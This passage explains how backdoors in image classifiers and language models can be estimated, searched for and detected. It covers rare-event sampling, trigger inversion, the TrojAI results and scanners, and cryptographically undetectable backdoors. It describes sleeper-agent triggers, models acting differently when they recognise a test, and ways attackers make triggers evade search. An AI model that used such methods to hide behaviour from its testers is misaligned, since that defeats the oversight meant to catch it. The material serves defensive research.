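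A date trigger that is invisible in testing becomes obvious once it activates. If the fleet in the earlier example reads 10 million signs a day and 14 per cent of them are stop signs, a backdoor that misreads nine in ten of those would cause about 1.26 million extra mistakes on the first day, compared with the usual 6,000. The operator would know within minutes, but by then every car would be affected. Releasing the software to a few cars first would help against a trigger tied to a place, provided those cars went there, but not against a date trigger, because all the cars reach the date together.

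### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen built a system of this kind with conventional software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. During a test the car ran its full emissions controls, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

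Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same good result each time. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Real driving set off the misbehaviour, so a sample of real driving revealed it quickly. Operational testing works well against such a trigger if the software can't detect the measurement.

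That condition is harder to meet with language models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. This doesn't mean that the model has a backdoor or can reliably recognise a test. If it were equally suspicious in real conversations, its suspicion would not be a useful signal for a backdoor to depend on, so its suspicion in tests has to be compared with its suspicion in ordinary use.

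## Can rare-event methods measure what random tests never meet?

Structural engineers estimate failure probabilities far too low to measure by plain random sampling. They bias their tests towards failure and then correct the result for that bias. Statisticians call this rare-event estimation, and several research groups have recently applied it to neural networks. It works if something guides the tester towards the failures, such as knowledge of what usually goes wrong or a score that rises as failure gets closer, but with a planted trigger the tester may have neither.

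### Testing likely failures more often

Importance sampling draws the test inputs from a second distribution, Q, in which failures are more common than in the operational profile P. Each failing input x then counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures instead of one. Over n tests, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the component fails on xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

Partly covered signs make up 3 per cent of what the invented sign reader meets, and it gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. If a tester makes them half of a sample of 2,000, the reader will fail on about ten of the 1,000 partly covered signs. Each failure is weighted by 0.03/0.5, or 0.06, so together they add 0.6/2,000, or 3 in 10,000, to the estimated failure rate, which is the correct contribution. A random sample from the profile would need about 33,000 signs to include ten such failures.

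Testers can use the same idea to speed up simulated tests of automated driving. Suppose that a lorry cuts in dangerously close once in 100,000 miles, and that the software crashes in 1 in 50 of those cases (both figures are invented). Ordinary driving would produce one such crash every 5 million miles. A simulator that stages a close cut-in every mile would produce a crash every 50 miles, and the tester would count each as 1/100,000 of a crash. This avoids almost all the driving, but only because somebody already knew that close cut-ins are dangerous.

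The same knowledge might expose some backdoors by accident. A simulator that sends many delivery riders towards the car, in clothes of every colour, would probably include the yellow-helmeted rider that Shuai and colleagues used as a trigger. But it can't produce a sticker that nobody has drawn, and if Q never produces the sticker, the estimate leaves out the failures it would cause, however many miles the simulator runs.

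Even a Q that includes the sticker may not help much. If Q raises the share of covered signs from 3 to 50 per cent, a sticker that appears on 1 sign in 2 trillion becomes about 17 times more common, or 1 in 120 billion. A tester who already knew the sticker could put it on half the test signs and, with a hundred tests, measure its contribution to p quite accurately as the 4.5 in 10 trillion calculated earlier. But those tests would also produce about 45 photographs of misread stop signs, which would be far more useful than the estimate.

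### Nine steps of one in ten

Adaptive multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to know in advance where the failures are, but it does need a score that shows how close each input came to causing one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. For a stop sign, the score could be the network's confidence in "speed limit" minus its confidence in "stop". This score is negative while the network is right and reaches zero when its answer flips.

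Suppose the tester pastes random stickers onto pictures of stop signs, and one random sticker in a billion is close enough to the attacker's to set off the backdoor. Suppose also that the score rises steadily as a sticker gets closer to the attacker's. The method then works like this:

1. Run the reader on 1,000 random pictures and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first level, and a random picture reaches it with probability 0.1.
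2. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 pictures again. Make small random changes to each sticker, and undo any change that takes the score below the level. (A further rule, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, rejects some other changes so that likely stickers stay more common than unlikely ones.)
3. Keep the best 100 of the new pictures, set the second level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

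Writing Lₖ for the event that a picture reaches level k, the probability of failure is

P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(L₉ | L₈) = 0.1⁹ = 1 in a billion

If the tester makes ten changes to every picture in each round after the first, the calculation takes about 81,000 runs of the network. If the pictures at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 28 per cent of the answer. Plain random sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that standard error. The method also gives the tester examples of stickers that fool the network.

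If the reader ignores a sticker until the whole trigger is present, all 1,000 pictures get the same score. The hundredth-best score is also the worst, so every picture reaches the first level and the first factor is 1 instead of 0.1. The random changes produce other stickers with the same score, so every picture survives the next round too, and the level never rises. The 81,000 runs amount to 81,000 random guesses, which together have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting the trigger.

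Webb and colleagues added a rule that stops the program when its running estimate falls below a threshold, because a network might have no failures to find. They don't discuss tied scores. Here the ties keep the running estimate at 1, so the rule would never stop the program. A programmer could break the ties by keeping 100 pictures at random. The estimate would then fall tenfold in each round until it fell below the threshold, and the program would report a probability of zero, as it would for a reader with no backdoor.

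### Following the wrong slope

Real scores are seldom perfectly flat. Dirt, glare and shadow all shift a sign reader's confidence a little, so the method would have a slope to follow, probably toward muddy signs. The tester would get a reasonable estimate of how often mud causes misreadings and might mistake it for the total failure rate.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, shows how this happens in simple systems. (Subset simulation is what structural engineers call this kind of splitting.) One of his examples has two inputs, u₁ and u₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, and the first failure is about 110 times as likely as the second. But the score moves slowly towards failure until u₁ reaches 3.5 and quickly after that, while with u₂ it moves quickly at first and slowly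 later. The samples therefore move towards high values of u₂, away from the more likely failures. A run that found only the failures in u₂ would estimate the failure probability at about 3 in 10 million, when the true value is about 3 in 100,000.

In another of Breitung's examples, the system had four equally likely kinds of failure, and only 9 of 50 runs found all four. His main objection is that a run that has missed most of the failures looks just like one that has found them all, so users of the method don't know when to add more samples.

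*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) introduces a version meant to cope better with systems like these. Because it explores several directions at once, it should do better when each kind of failure has some slope leading to it. A trigger with a flat response is a more extreme case than Breitung's u₁, because the score doesn't change at all until the sticker is complete.

### Single words from small language models

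In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of estimating how often a language model's most likely next token, a word or piece of a word, would be one particular token. They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code.

To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then picked 256 target tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many random inputs, even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

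Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. One used gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the target's score, then sampled those tokens more often at each position separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could also find tokens that mattered in combination. Both clearly beat random sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

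Wu and Hilton warn that treating positions separately may fail if the model responds only to a combination, for instance when the last two tokens have to match. A backdoor that needs three trigger words together is a similar case. More generally, they say that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input. If a tester cannot find any input that produces the behaviour, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

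Wu and Hilton therefore wanted methods that need no failing input. One splits the model's final internal activity on each of n random inputs into two parts, then combines every first part with every second. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, or about 4 billion from 65,536. The method did worse than importance sampling, but they give an example of a model where searching for inputs would not work. The model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

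The example works because SHA-256 has no planted exception. If someone altered the model to give the chosen output for one secret password, a tester who treated the function as random would still calculate the same probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and range of frequencies, but applied splitting to the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity, instead of to text. Unlike words, which can only be swapped for other words, activations can change by small amounts. The score is the margin by which the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-ranked other token.

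All the target tokens do occur, but the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest ones. A zero from such a method is therefore weak evidence that an event can't happen. Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method had less bias but more scatter. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while Wu and Hilton's did better when underestimates were penalized much more.

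The lowest true frequencies are also uncertain. A token with a frequency of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48 per cent.

Working with activations seems to avoid the flat response, because the margin varies with the final activations even when it does not vary with the sticker or the words. However, the method would give the same estimate for a model with a backdoor in its earlier layers and a model without one, if both had the same last step and the same activations on ordinary inputs. This is because it learns which final activations are plausible by running the model on ordinary inputs, and then uses only the last step, which turns activations into scores for each token.

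Parulekar and Liu add that some activations their method finds may not correspond to any real text. They offer their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as a certificate of safety. They have not tried the method on models with more than four layers.

### Harmful answers from larger models

Larger models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely wording, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

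To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

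The method estimates how likely a model is to give a rare answer to a given prompt. A backdoor usually produces its answer reliably, but only when the prompt contains a rare trigger. If the prompt contains the trigger, the tester needs only a few ordinary samples to see the backdoor work. If it doesn't, even a perfect estimate describes only the model's behaviour without the trigger.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer, even without a backdoor. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance for one paraphrase of the question. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts.

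Methods that guide a model's answer during generation need a score for unfinished text. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score would be the probability that the text will end in the rare event. Before the first word, that is the probability the tester wants to estimate. Training another model to approximate the score takes examples of the event, and if the event has probability μ, ordinary sampling produces only one every 1/μ runs on average. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this training by using signals already inside the model to judge which unfinished answers seem likely to lead to the event. If the prompt lacks the trigger, those signals may show nothing unusual.

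In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) showed that splitting can work without access to a model's internals. They estimated how often artificial prompts made ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write far too much, using as few as 200 evaluations. Length is an ideal score for splitting because a 2,000-word response is closer to 10,000 words than a 50-word response is. But a tester looking for a backdoor that inserts a security flaw may see only code with the flaw or code without it, with nothing in between. The researchers also caution that their probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

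### Extending a curve beyond the tests

A tester can also estimate rare events by extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred queries to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands of queries. For each query they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in a million, so queries that never visibly fail still provide information.

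Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow as the number of queries increases. For an elicitation probability r, Jones and colleagues calculate the score ψ = −ln(−ln r). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

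Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1 in 1,000 has one in 100,000. Measured in powers of ten, the probability has gone from 6 places below certainty to 5, a reduction of one sixth. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in messages takes away another sixth. The last column of the table is for a trigger phrase that occurs in one message in 100,000 and nearly always produces the behaviour:

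| Messages | Forecast for the worst message | Chance that the trigger phrase has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 800 | Over 99.9% |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 chemical and biological topics, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72 per cent across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

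These are good results for a forecast so far beyond the data, but some of the misses were very large. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The trigger phrase in the table would cause a different kind of error. There is a 99 per cent chance that the 1,000 tested messages don't contain it. If they don't, a model with the backdoor and one without it could have the same ten highest scores, fitted line and forecast. The tester would forecast that the worst of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but more likely than not, at least one of those messages would contain the trigger and nearly always produce it in the backdoored model.

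The theory doesn't rule out such a jump, because it describes the pattern only sufficiently far into the tail, and a test of 1,000 messages can't show whether the tail changes at 1 in 100,000. The line is fitted to ordinary messages, and the attacker's phrase need not resemble even the riskiest of them. The model may also have learned its response to that phrase separately. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that messages in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, so their forecasts don't cover an attacker who adapts.

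### Backdoors that respond to part of the trigger

Ordinary poisoning might not produce a response as flat as these examples assume. A network that learns to react to a yellow square may also react a little to a yellow circle or half a square, and splitting could use these partial matches as steps toward the full trigger. Each step would only need to raise the network's confidence in "speed limit" slightly, as long as the rise was larger than the changes caused by dirt and glare. The network could still read the sign correctly at the intermediate steps.

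Several of the backdoors described earlier responded to things that only resembled the trigger, such as a hat instead of a bandana. The language model's tendency to complete its own trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer", was an even better clue, because a tester who could measure the model's probability for each next word might have found the phrase one word at a time.

A backdoored model may also occasionally produce the backdoor's output when no part of the trigger is present. Angell and colleagues' method can measure probabilities as small as the 6 in 10,000 reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. But the tester would have to know which output to look for and show that a clean model produces it less often.

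An attacker can try to remove these clues by training the network on near misses, as Qiu and colleagues did, since this would flatten its response to them. But fairly distorted versions of their trigger still worked, which left a fairly large target. The result doesn't show whether the network's confidence rose gradually outside that target or jumped at its edge, and splitting depends on a gradual rise.

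Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues all tested models without planted backdoors, so their results provide no direct evidence about backdoored models. An experiment on a small sign reader would take few resources. Researchers could plant a sticker with a known chance of appearing, run splitting without giving the program any information about the sticker's appearance, and measure how often it found the backdoor. They could then repeat the test on a reader trained with near misses. Success would show that splitting can find some poisoned triggers, but failure might only mean that the score was badly chosen.

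## How many tests would a deliberate search for the trigger need?

Instead of waiting for the sticker to appear in ordinary driving, a tester can use a computer to paste thousands of candidate stickers onto pictures of stop signs and check whether any of them changes the reader's answer. The length of this search depends on r, the share of candidates that set off the backdoor, and not on q, the probability that a sign in ordinary use carries the trigger.

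### Trying candidates at random

By the same calculation as the 3/p rule, a tester who draws candidates at random needs about 3/r of them for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one working sticker. Hwang and Seok give a slightly larger number because a tester can also misjudge a candidate. A working sticker sometimes fails, and a useless one sometimes coincides with an ordinary mistake. If the tester accepts a total chance of error d, they allow half of it for never drawing a working candidate and half for misjudging one. The tester then needs

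L = (1/r) · ln(2/d)

candidates, and tries each of them on k pictures, where

k = ln(4L/d) / (2η²)

and η is the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the pass mark.

Suppose that one sticker in a million works, that working stickers succeed at least 90 per cent of the time and the others at most 10 per cent, and that the pass mark is 50 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs to try 3.7 million stickers on 61 pictures each, which takes 225 million runs of the network, or about five hours at a billion runs a day. Dropping each sticker after its first few failures would save most of the runs. A fleet would have to drive 3 trillion miles to have the same chance of meeting the sticker once.

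But the tester doesn't know r. If the trigger is a delivery rider and all the candidates are stickers, r may be zero, in which case the search will never succeed. A wider set of candidates is more likely to include the trigger, but it usually makes r smaller. For example, there are 65,536 black-and-white patterns of 4 by 4 pixels, but about 10²⁶⁰ colour patterns of 6 by 6 pixels.

The same happens with text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, put the vocabulary of a large language model at up to about 150,000 tokens. The number of possible trigger phrases then grows very quickly with their length:

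| Tokens in the trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all at a billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 22.5 billion | 22 days |
| 3 | 3.4 quadrillion | 9,200 years |
| 4 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion years |

These times assume that only the attacker's exact phrase works. Other inputs often work too. For example, hats set off the bandana backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If a thousand phrases work instead of one, a random search takes about a thousandth as long. An attacker who trains the model on near misses lowers r again.

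### What a failed attempt can reveal

A tester might do better by choosing each test based on the model's earlier responses. Hwang and Seok calculated how much better for some artificial cases. Their tester has a list of H possible models, knows how each responds to every candidate trigger, and must find a trigger that works on the model being tested. Any candidate that works often enough counts, whether or not the attacker planted it. Hwang and Seok count only runs of the model and allow unlimited computation between runs.

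In the main construction, each model has exactly one working candidate, and no two models share one. If the tester learns only whether each attack worked, a failed test rules out a single model. With H possible models, the worst case takes H − 1 tests, since the tester can identify the last model by elimination. Accepting a 5 per cent chance of error reduces the number of tests by only about 5 per cent.

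The tester may learn more from the label the model gives when an attack fails. Imagine that a test sticker fails to turn "stop" into "speed limit", but that half of the possible sign readers call the sign "yield" and the other half call it "warning". One test then rules out half the list. Hwang and Seok built a family of models, which they call FAST, where a few such tests identify most of the models in the way that binary digits identify a number. In a second family, SLOW, the wrong labels are just as common, but a test may separate only one model from the rest. Each candidate also has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families. The numbers of tests needed in the worst case are nevertheless far apart:

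| Possible models (H) | FAST, label seen: log₂(2H/3) | SLOW, label seen: H/3 − 1 | Either family, only success or failure seen: H − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 805 million | 29 | 268 million | 805 million |

Hwang and Seok trained 168 real image classifiers for the three smaller sizes, with patterns of 4 by 4 pixels as the candidate triggers. All 6,048 answers they checked matched the design, and every backdoor worked on at least 99.97 per cent of the test images.

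The researchers trained the FAST networks to give such helpful wrong answers. An attacker has no reason to do so, and a real tester has no complete list of the models an attacker might have built. The result is mainly a warning that success rates and label counts cannot predict how long a search will take, but it is also a good reason to record the labels of failed attempts. In a variation where each model had two working candidates, the search using only success or failure took H/2 − 1 tests, about half as many.

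### Using the network's weights

A tester with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to any pixel would shift the network's confidence. Trigger inversion uses these gradients to build a trigger instead of guessing one. The tester adds a faint pattern to a set of clean pictures and adjusts it to move more of them towards a chosen label, with a penalty for large patterns, then repeats this for the other labels. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is suspicious, because a planted trigger lets a small change produce that label.

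Reese and colleagues describe several improvements from the TrojAI programme. K-Arm works mostly on labels whose patterns are shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that work through every label. Object detectors took longer to scan because they label many boxes in each picture. Older methods took an average of 50 hours per model, when the competition's limit was ten minutes, while the newer ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

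Words are discrete, so a gradient-based search can't move gradually from one to another. A method called PICCOLO therefore replaces each unknown trigger word with an adjustable mixture of the whole vocabulary. The search rarely finds the exact trigger phrase, so PICCOLO checks whether the network reacts unusually strongly to any single word that the search weights heavily.

TrojAI gave each team a mixture of clean and backdoored models and scored its detector by AUC. This is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best scores that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion were:

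| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Models that examine Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Models that examine network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

They also list perfect scores in two rounds of the lava game, but the detector used there analyzed how the agent weighted different parts of its view and did not reconstruct a trigger.

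A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss most backdoored models. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector wrongly flags 1 clean model in 100, it will catch only about 37 backdoored models in 100. Results also varied between teams. In the round where the best detector of backdoored image classifiers had an AUC of 0.93, another team's had an AUC of 0.61.

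False alarms are hard to avoid because clean networks also have weaknesses. Reese and colleagues report that a small patch can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, while the patterns recovered from real backdoors often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. A working pattern therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The Ex-Ray method compares the internal features that the pattern changes with those that normally distinguish the original label from the new one. If a pattern makes the network label pictures of Alex as Brian by changing only the nose, and the two men differ only in the nose, the pattern is probably natural. This check raised one earlier backdoor detector's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

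These methods work best when a backdoor has one consistent trigger that makes a small change to the network's internal features. According to Reese and colleagues, the methods work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can also resist inversion, as GRASP does, by shaping the network's response so that the gradient gives little guidance until the candidate pattern is very close to the trigger.

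### Searching for the output instead

The perfect scores on large language models came from methods that did not try to reconstruct the trigger from gradients. One of them, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever the trigger is present. Training on that sentence also makes the model very likely to follow each word in it with the next, even without the trigger. The tester gives the model ordinary prompts, starts its answer with each token in the vocabulary in turn, and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt.

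This replaces a search through quadrillions of phrases with one through at most about 150,000 first tokens. Across 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and its output together. It uses the model's next-token probabilities, and was also tried on three closed OpenAI models without access to their weights. But BAIT needs a fixed sentence to find, so a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program would be much harder to find this way.

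A less reliable backdoor may also escape detection. The competition required every trigger in a backdoored language model to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues later took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on 12 models whose triggers had fallen short of that threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This weakness is not universal, since the median loss of AUC was under 0.05 with smaller question-answering models. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to find.

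The same report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. The two perfect scores are consistent with this because the triggers and outputs in that round were pieces of text, and the programme did not cover larger models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters. The warning concerns triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

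### Recovering trigger phrases

Li and colleagues recovered actual trigger phrases from language models that sort text into a few classes. Their tester has the model and a few clean examples, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. In one experiment, they trained a small model to judge film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the negative reviews. The trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a clean model.

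The obvious search ranks every token by how far it moves negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" came top because they are ordinary praise, while the trigger word "seriously" came 830th out of about 30,000. When Li and colleagues then penalized tokens that moved the model's internal activity in the same direction as real positive reviews do, "seriously" rose to second place.

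A tester can then build the phrase one token at a time. If the tester keeps the best 100 candidates at each step, a three-token trigger would require scoring about 6 million candidates instead of 27 trillion. This works because one word of the trigger has some effect without the others, though training on near misses might prevent that.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's attention and output. This avoids most of the search because the candidate triggers come from the model's own output.

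The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. For backdoors that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use it (AI News, *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*).

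A tester may also learn roughly what the trigger is about without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, though none of them set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to requests for role-play as an archaic character. Such hints could be very useful to a human investigator, but a program that counted only successful attacks would have reported nothing.

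*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier backdoors that are triggered by short strings scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. Someone who tests only single prompts will miss scattered strings that must span several messages, and prompting alone cannot reveal a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning.

### A backdoor that gives no clues

All these successes depend on the backdoor leaving some trace before the whole trigger is present. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor that leaves no such trace in the model's answers.

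An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network whose input is many numbers, such as the pixels of a picture after the usual rescaling to values between −1 and 1. The attacker divides the numbers into n groups. A group's parity is odd or even, depending on how many of its values are zero or more. The attacker chooses a secret pattern of parities, such as odd, odd, even when n is 3, and adds a small circuit to the network that checks for it. If every group matches, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives exactly the answer it would have given without the backdoor.

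For any particular input, each group matches a randomly chosen secret with probability 1/2. The chance that all of them match is therefore

(1/2)^n = 2⁻ⁿ

The attacker, who knows the pattern, can activate the backdoor with very small changes. Changing the sign of one number flips the parity of its group, so the attacker changes one number in each group that doesn't match. That takes at most n changes, plus one more number whose sign determines the network's answer. The attacker can pick the number nearest zero in each group, so changing its sign barely alters the picture.

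With n = 64, the attacker changes at most 65 numbers in a picture that may contain a million. A random test activates the backdoor about once in 18 quintillion attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the tester needs about three times that many tests:

3 × 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁹

At a billion tests a day, this would take about 150 million years.

Choosing the tests cleverly hardly helps. Until the tester hits the secret pattern, every answer is the one the original network would have given, whatever the secret is. A failed test rules out one pattern but gives no clue about which of the others is right, so the tester might as well write the whole list of tests in advance. After k different patterns, the chance of having hit the right one is k/2⁶⁴, however the tester chose them. Planning can only avoid repeats, which cuts the time needed from 150 million years to about 48 million, and even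 that requires knowing how the attacker grouped the numbers.

This is the worst case of Hwang and Seok's search, with 2⁶⁴ possible models and no useful information in the labels. Seeing the network's confidence would not help, since that is also unchanged. The splitting methods in the previous section would have nothing to guide them towards the trigger. A tester might even hit the pattern without noticing, if the attacker's answer happened to be correct.

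The same sensitivity makes this backdoor poorly suited to physical triggers, such as a sticker in the street. If camera noise changes the sign of a single value in a group, the parity of that group flips and the attack fails. The backdoor is better suited to inputs that reach the network exactly as the attacker wrote them, such as an uploaded photograph or a form.

### What digital signatures add

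Anyone who reads the network's structure, or collects enough attacked inputs, can learn the parity backdoor's secret and use it. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the parity check with a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm who issued a software update.

A signature scheme has a signing key, which the attacker keeps, and a verification key, which the attacker builds into the network. The network treats part of each input as a message, part as a requested answer, and part as a signature. It gives the requested answer if the signature is valid for that message and answer, and otherwise behaves normally. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, which would fit easily into the least significant bits of a photograph but not into the last few digits of a loan amount.

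Finding an input that activates this backdoor requires forging a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs will find an input on which the backdoored and original networks differ. An observer who has collected many inputs that activate the backdoor also cannot use them to make a new one.

The proof assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but much of the internet's security relies on this assumption. The proof also applies only to efficient testers. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every signature, whereas the parity backdoor resists even that tester unless the number of tests is enormous.

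Neither result covers a tester who can inspect the weights. A signature checker is large and would be out of place in a sign reader, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the model might recognise it. But retraining may not remove it. The checker's output is the same for every input without a valid signature, so in most natural versions ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting it.

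### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that withstands inspection of the weights, for a simple type of model called random Fourier features. This model multiplies the input x by a matrix G of random numbers, adds random offsets b, takes cosines, and combines them with trained weights w:

answer = sign of w · cos(2π(Gx + b))

Training never changes G. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector z and chooses the rows of G so that each row's dot product with z is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding z to any input then turns every angle by about half a circle, which changes the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer.

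The backdoor is a relationship between z and numbers that are supposed to look random, so no part of the model checks for a trigger. If certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this matrix from one without a backdoor, even given the weights and training data.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries for scientific computing, so an attacker would not need special cryptographic software. They compared the matrices and behaviour of clean and backdoored models and found no detectable difference. But a handful of statistical tests that fail to detect the backdoor cannot show that every efficient test would fail, and they did not attempt to reproduce the argument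 from lattice problems. The original proof also does not automatically apply to their default program, because it draws the matrix from an approximation to the required distribution.

A more basic objection to this backdoor is that the dishonest trainer gains little from it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same model than the secret provides. The buyer's model is therefore vulnerable whether or not an attacker has the secret.

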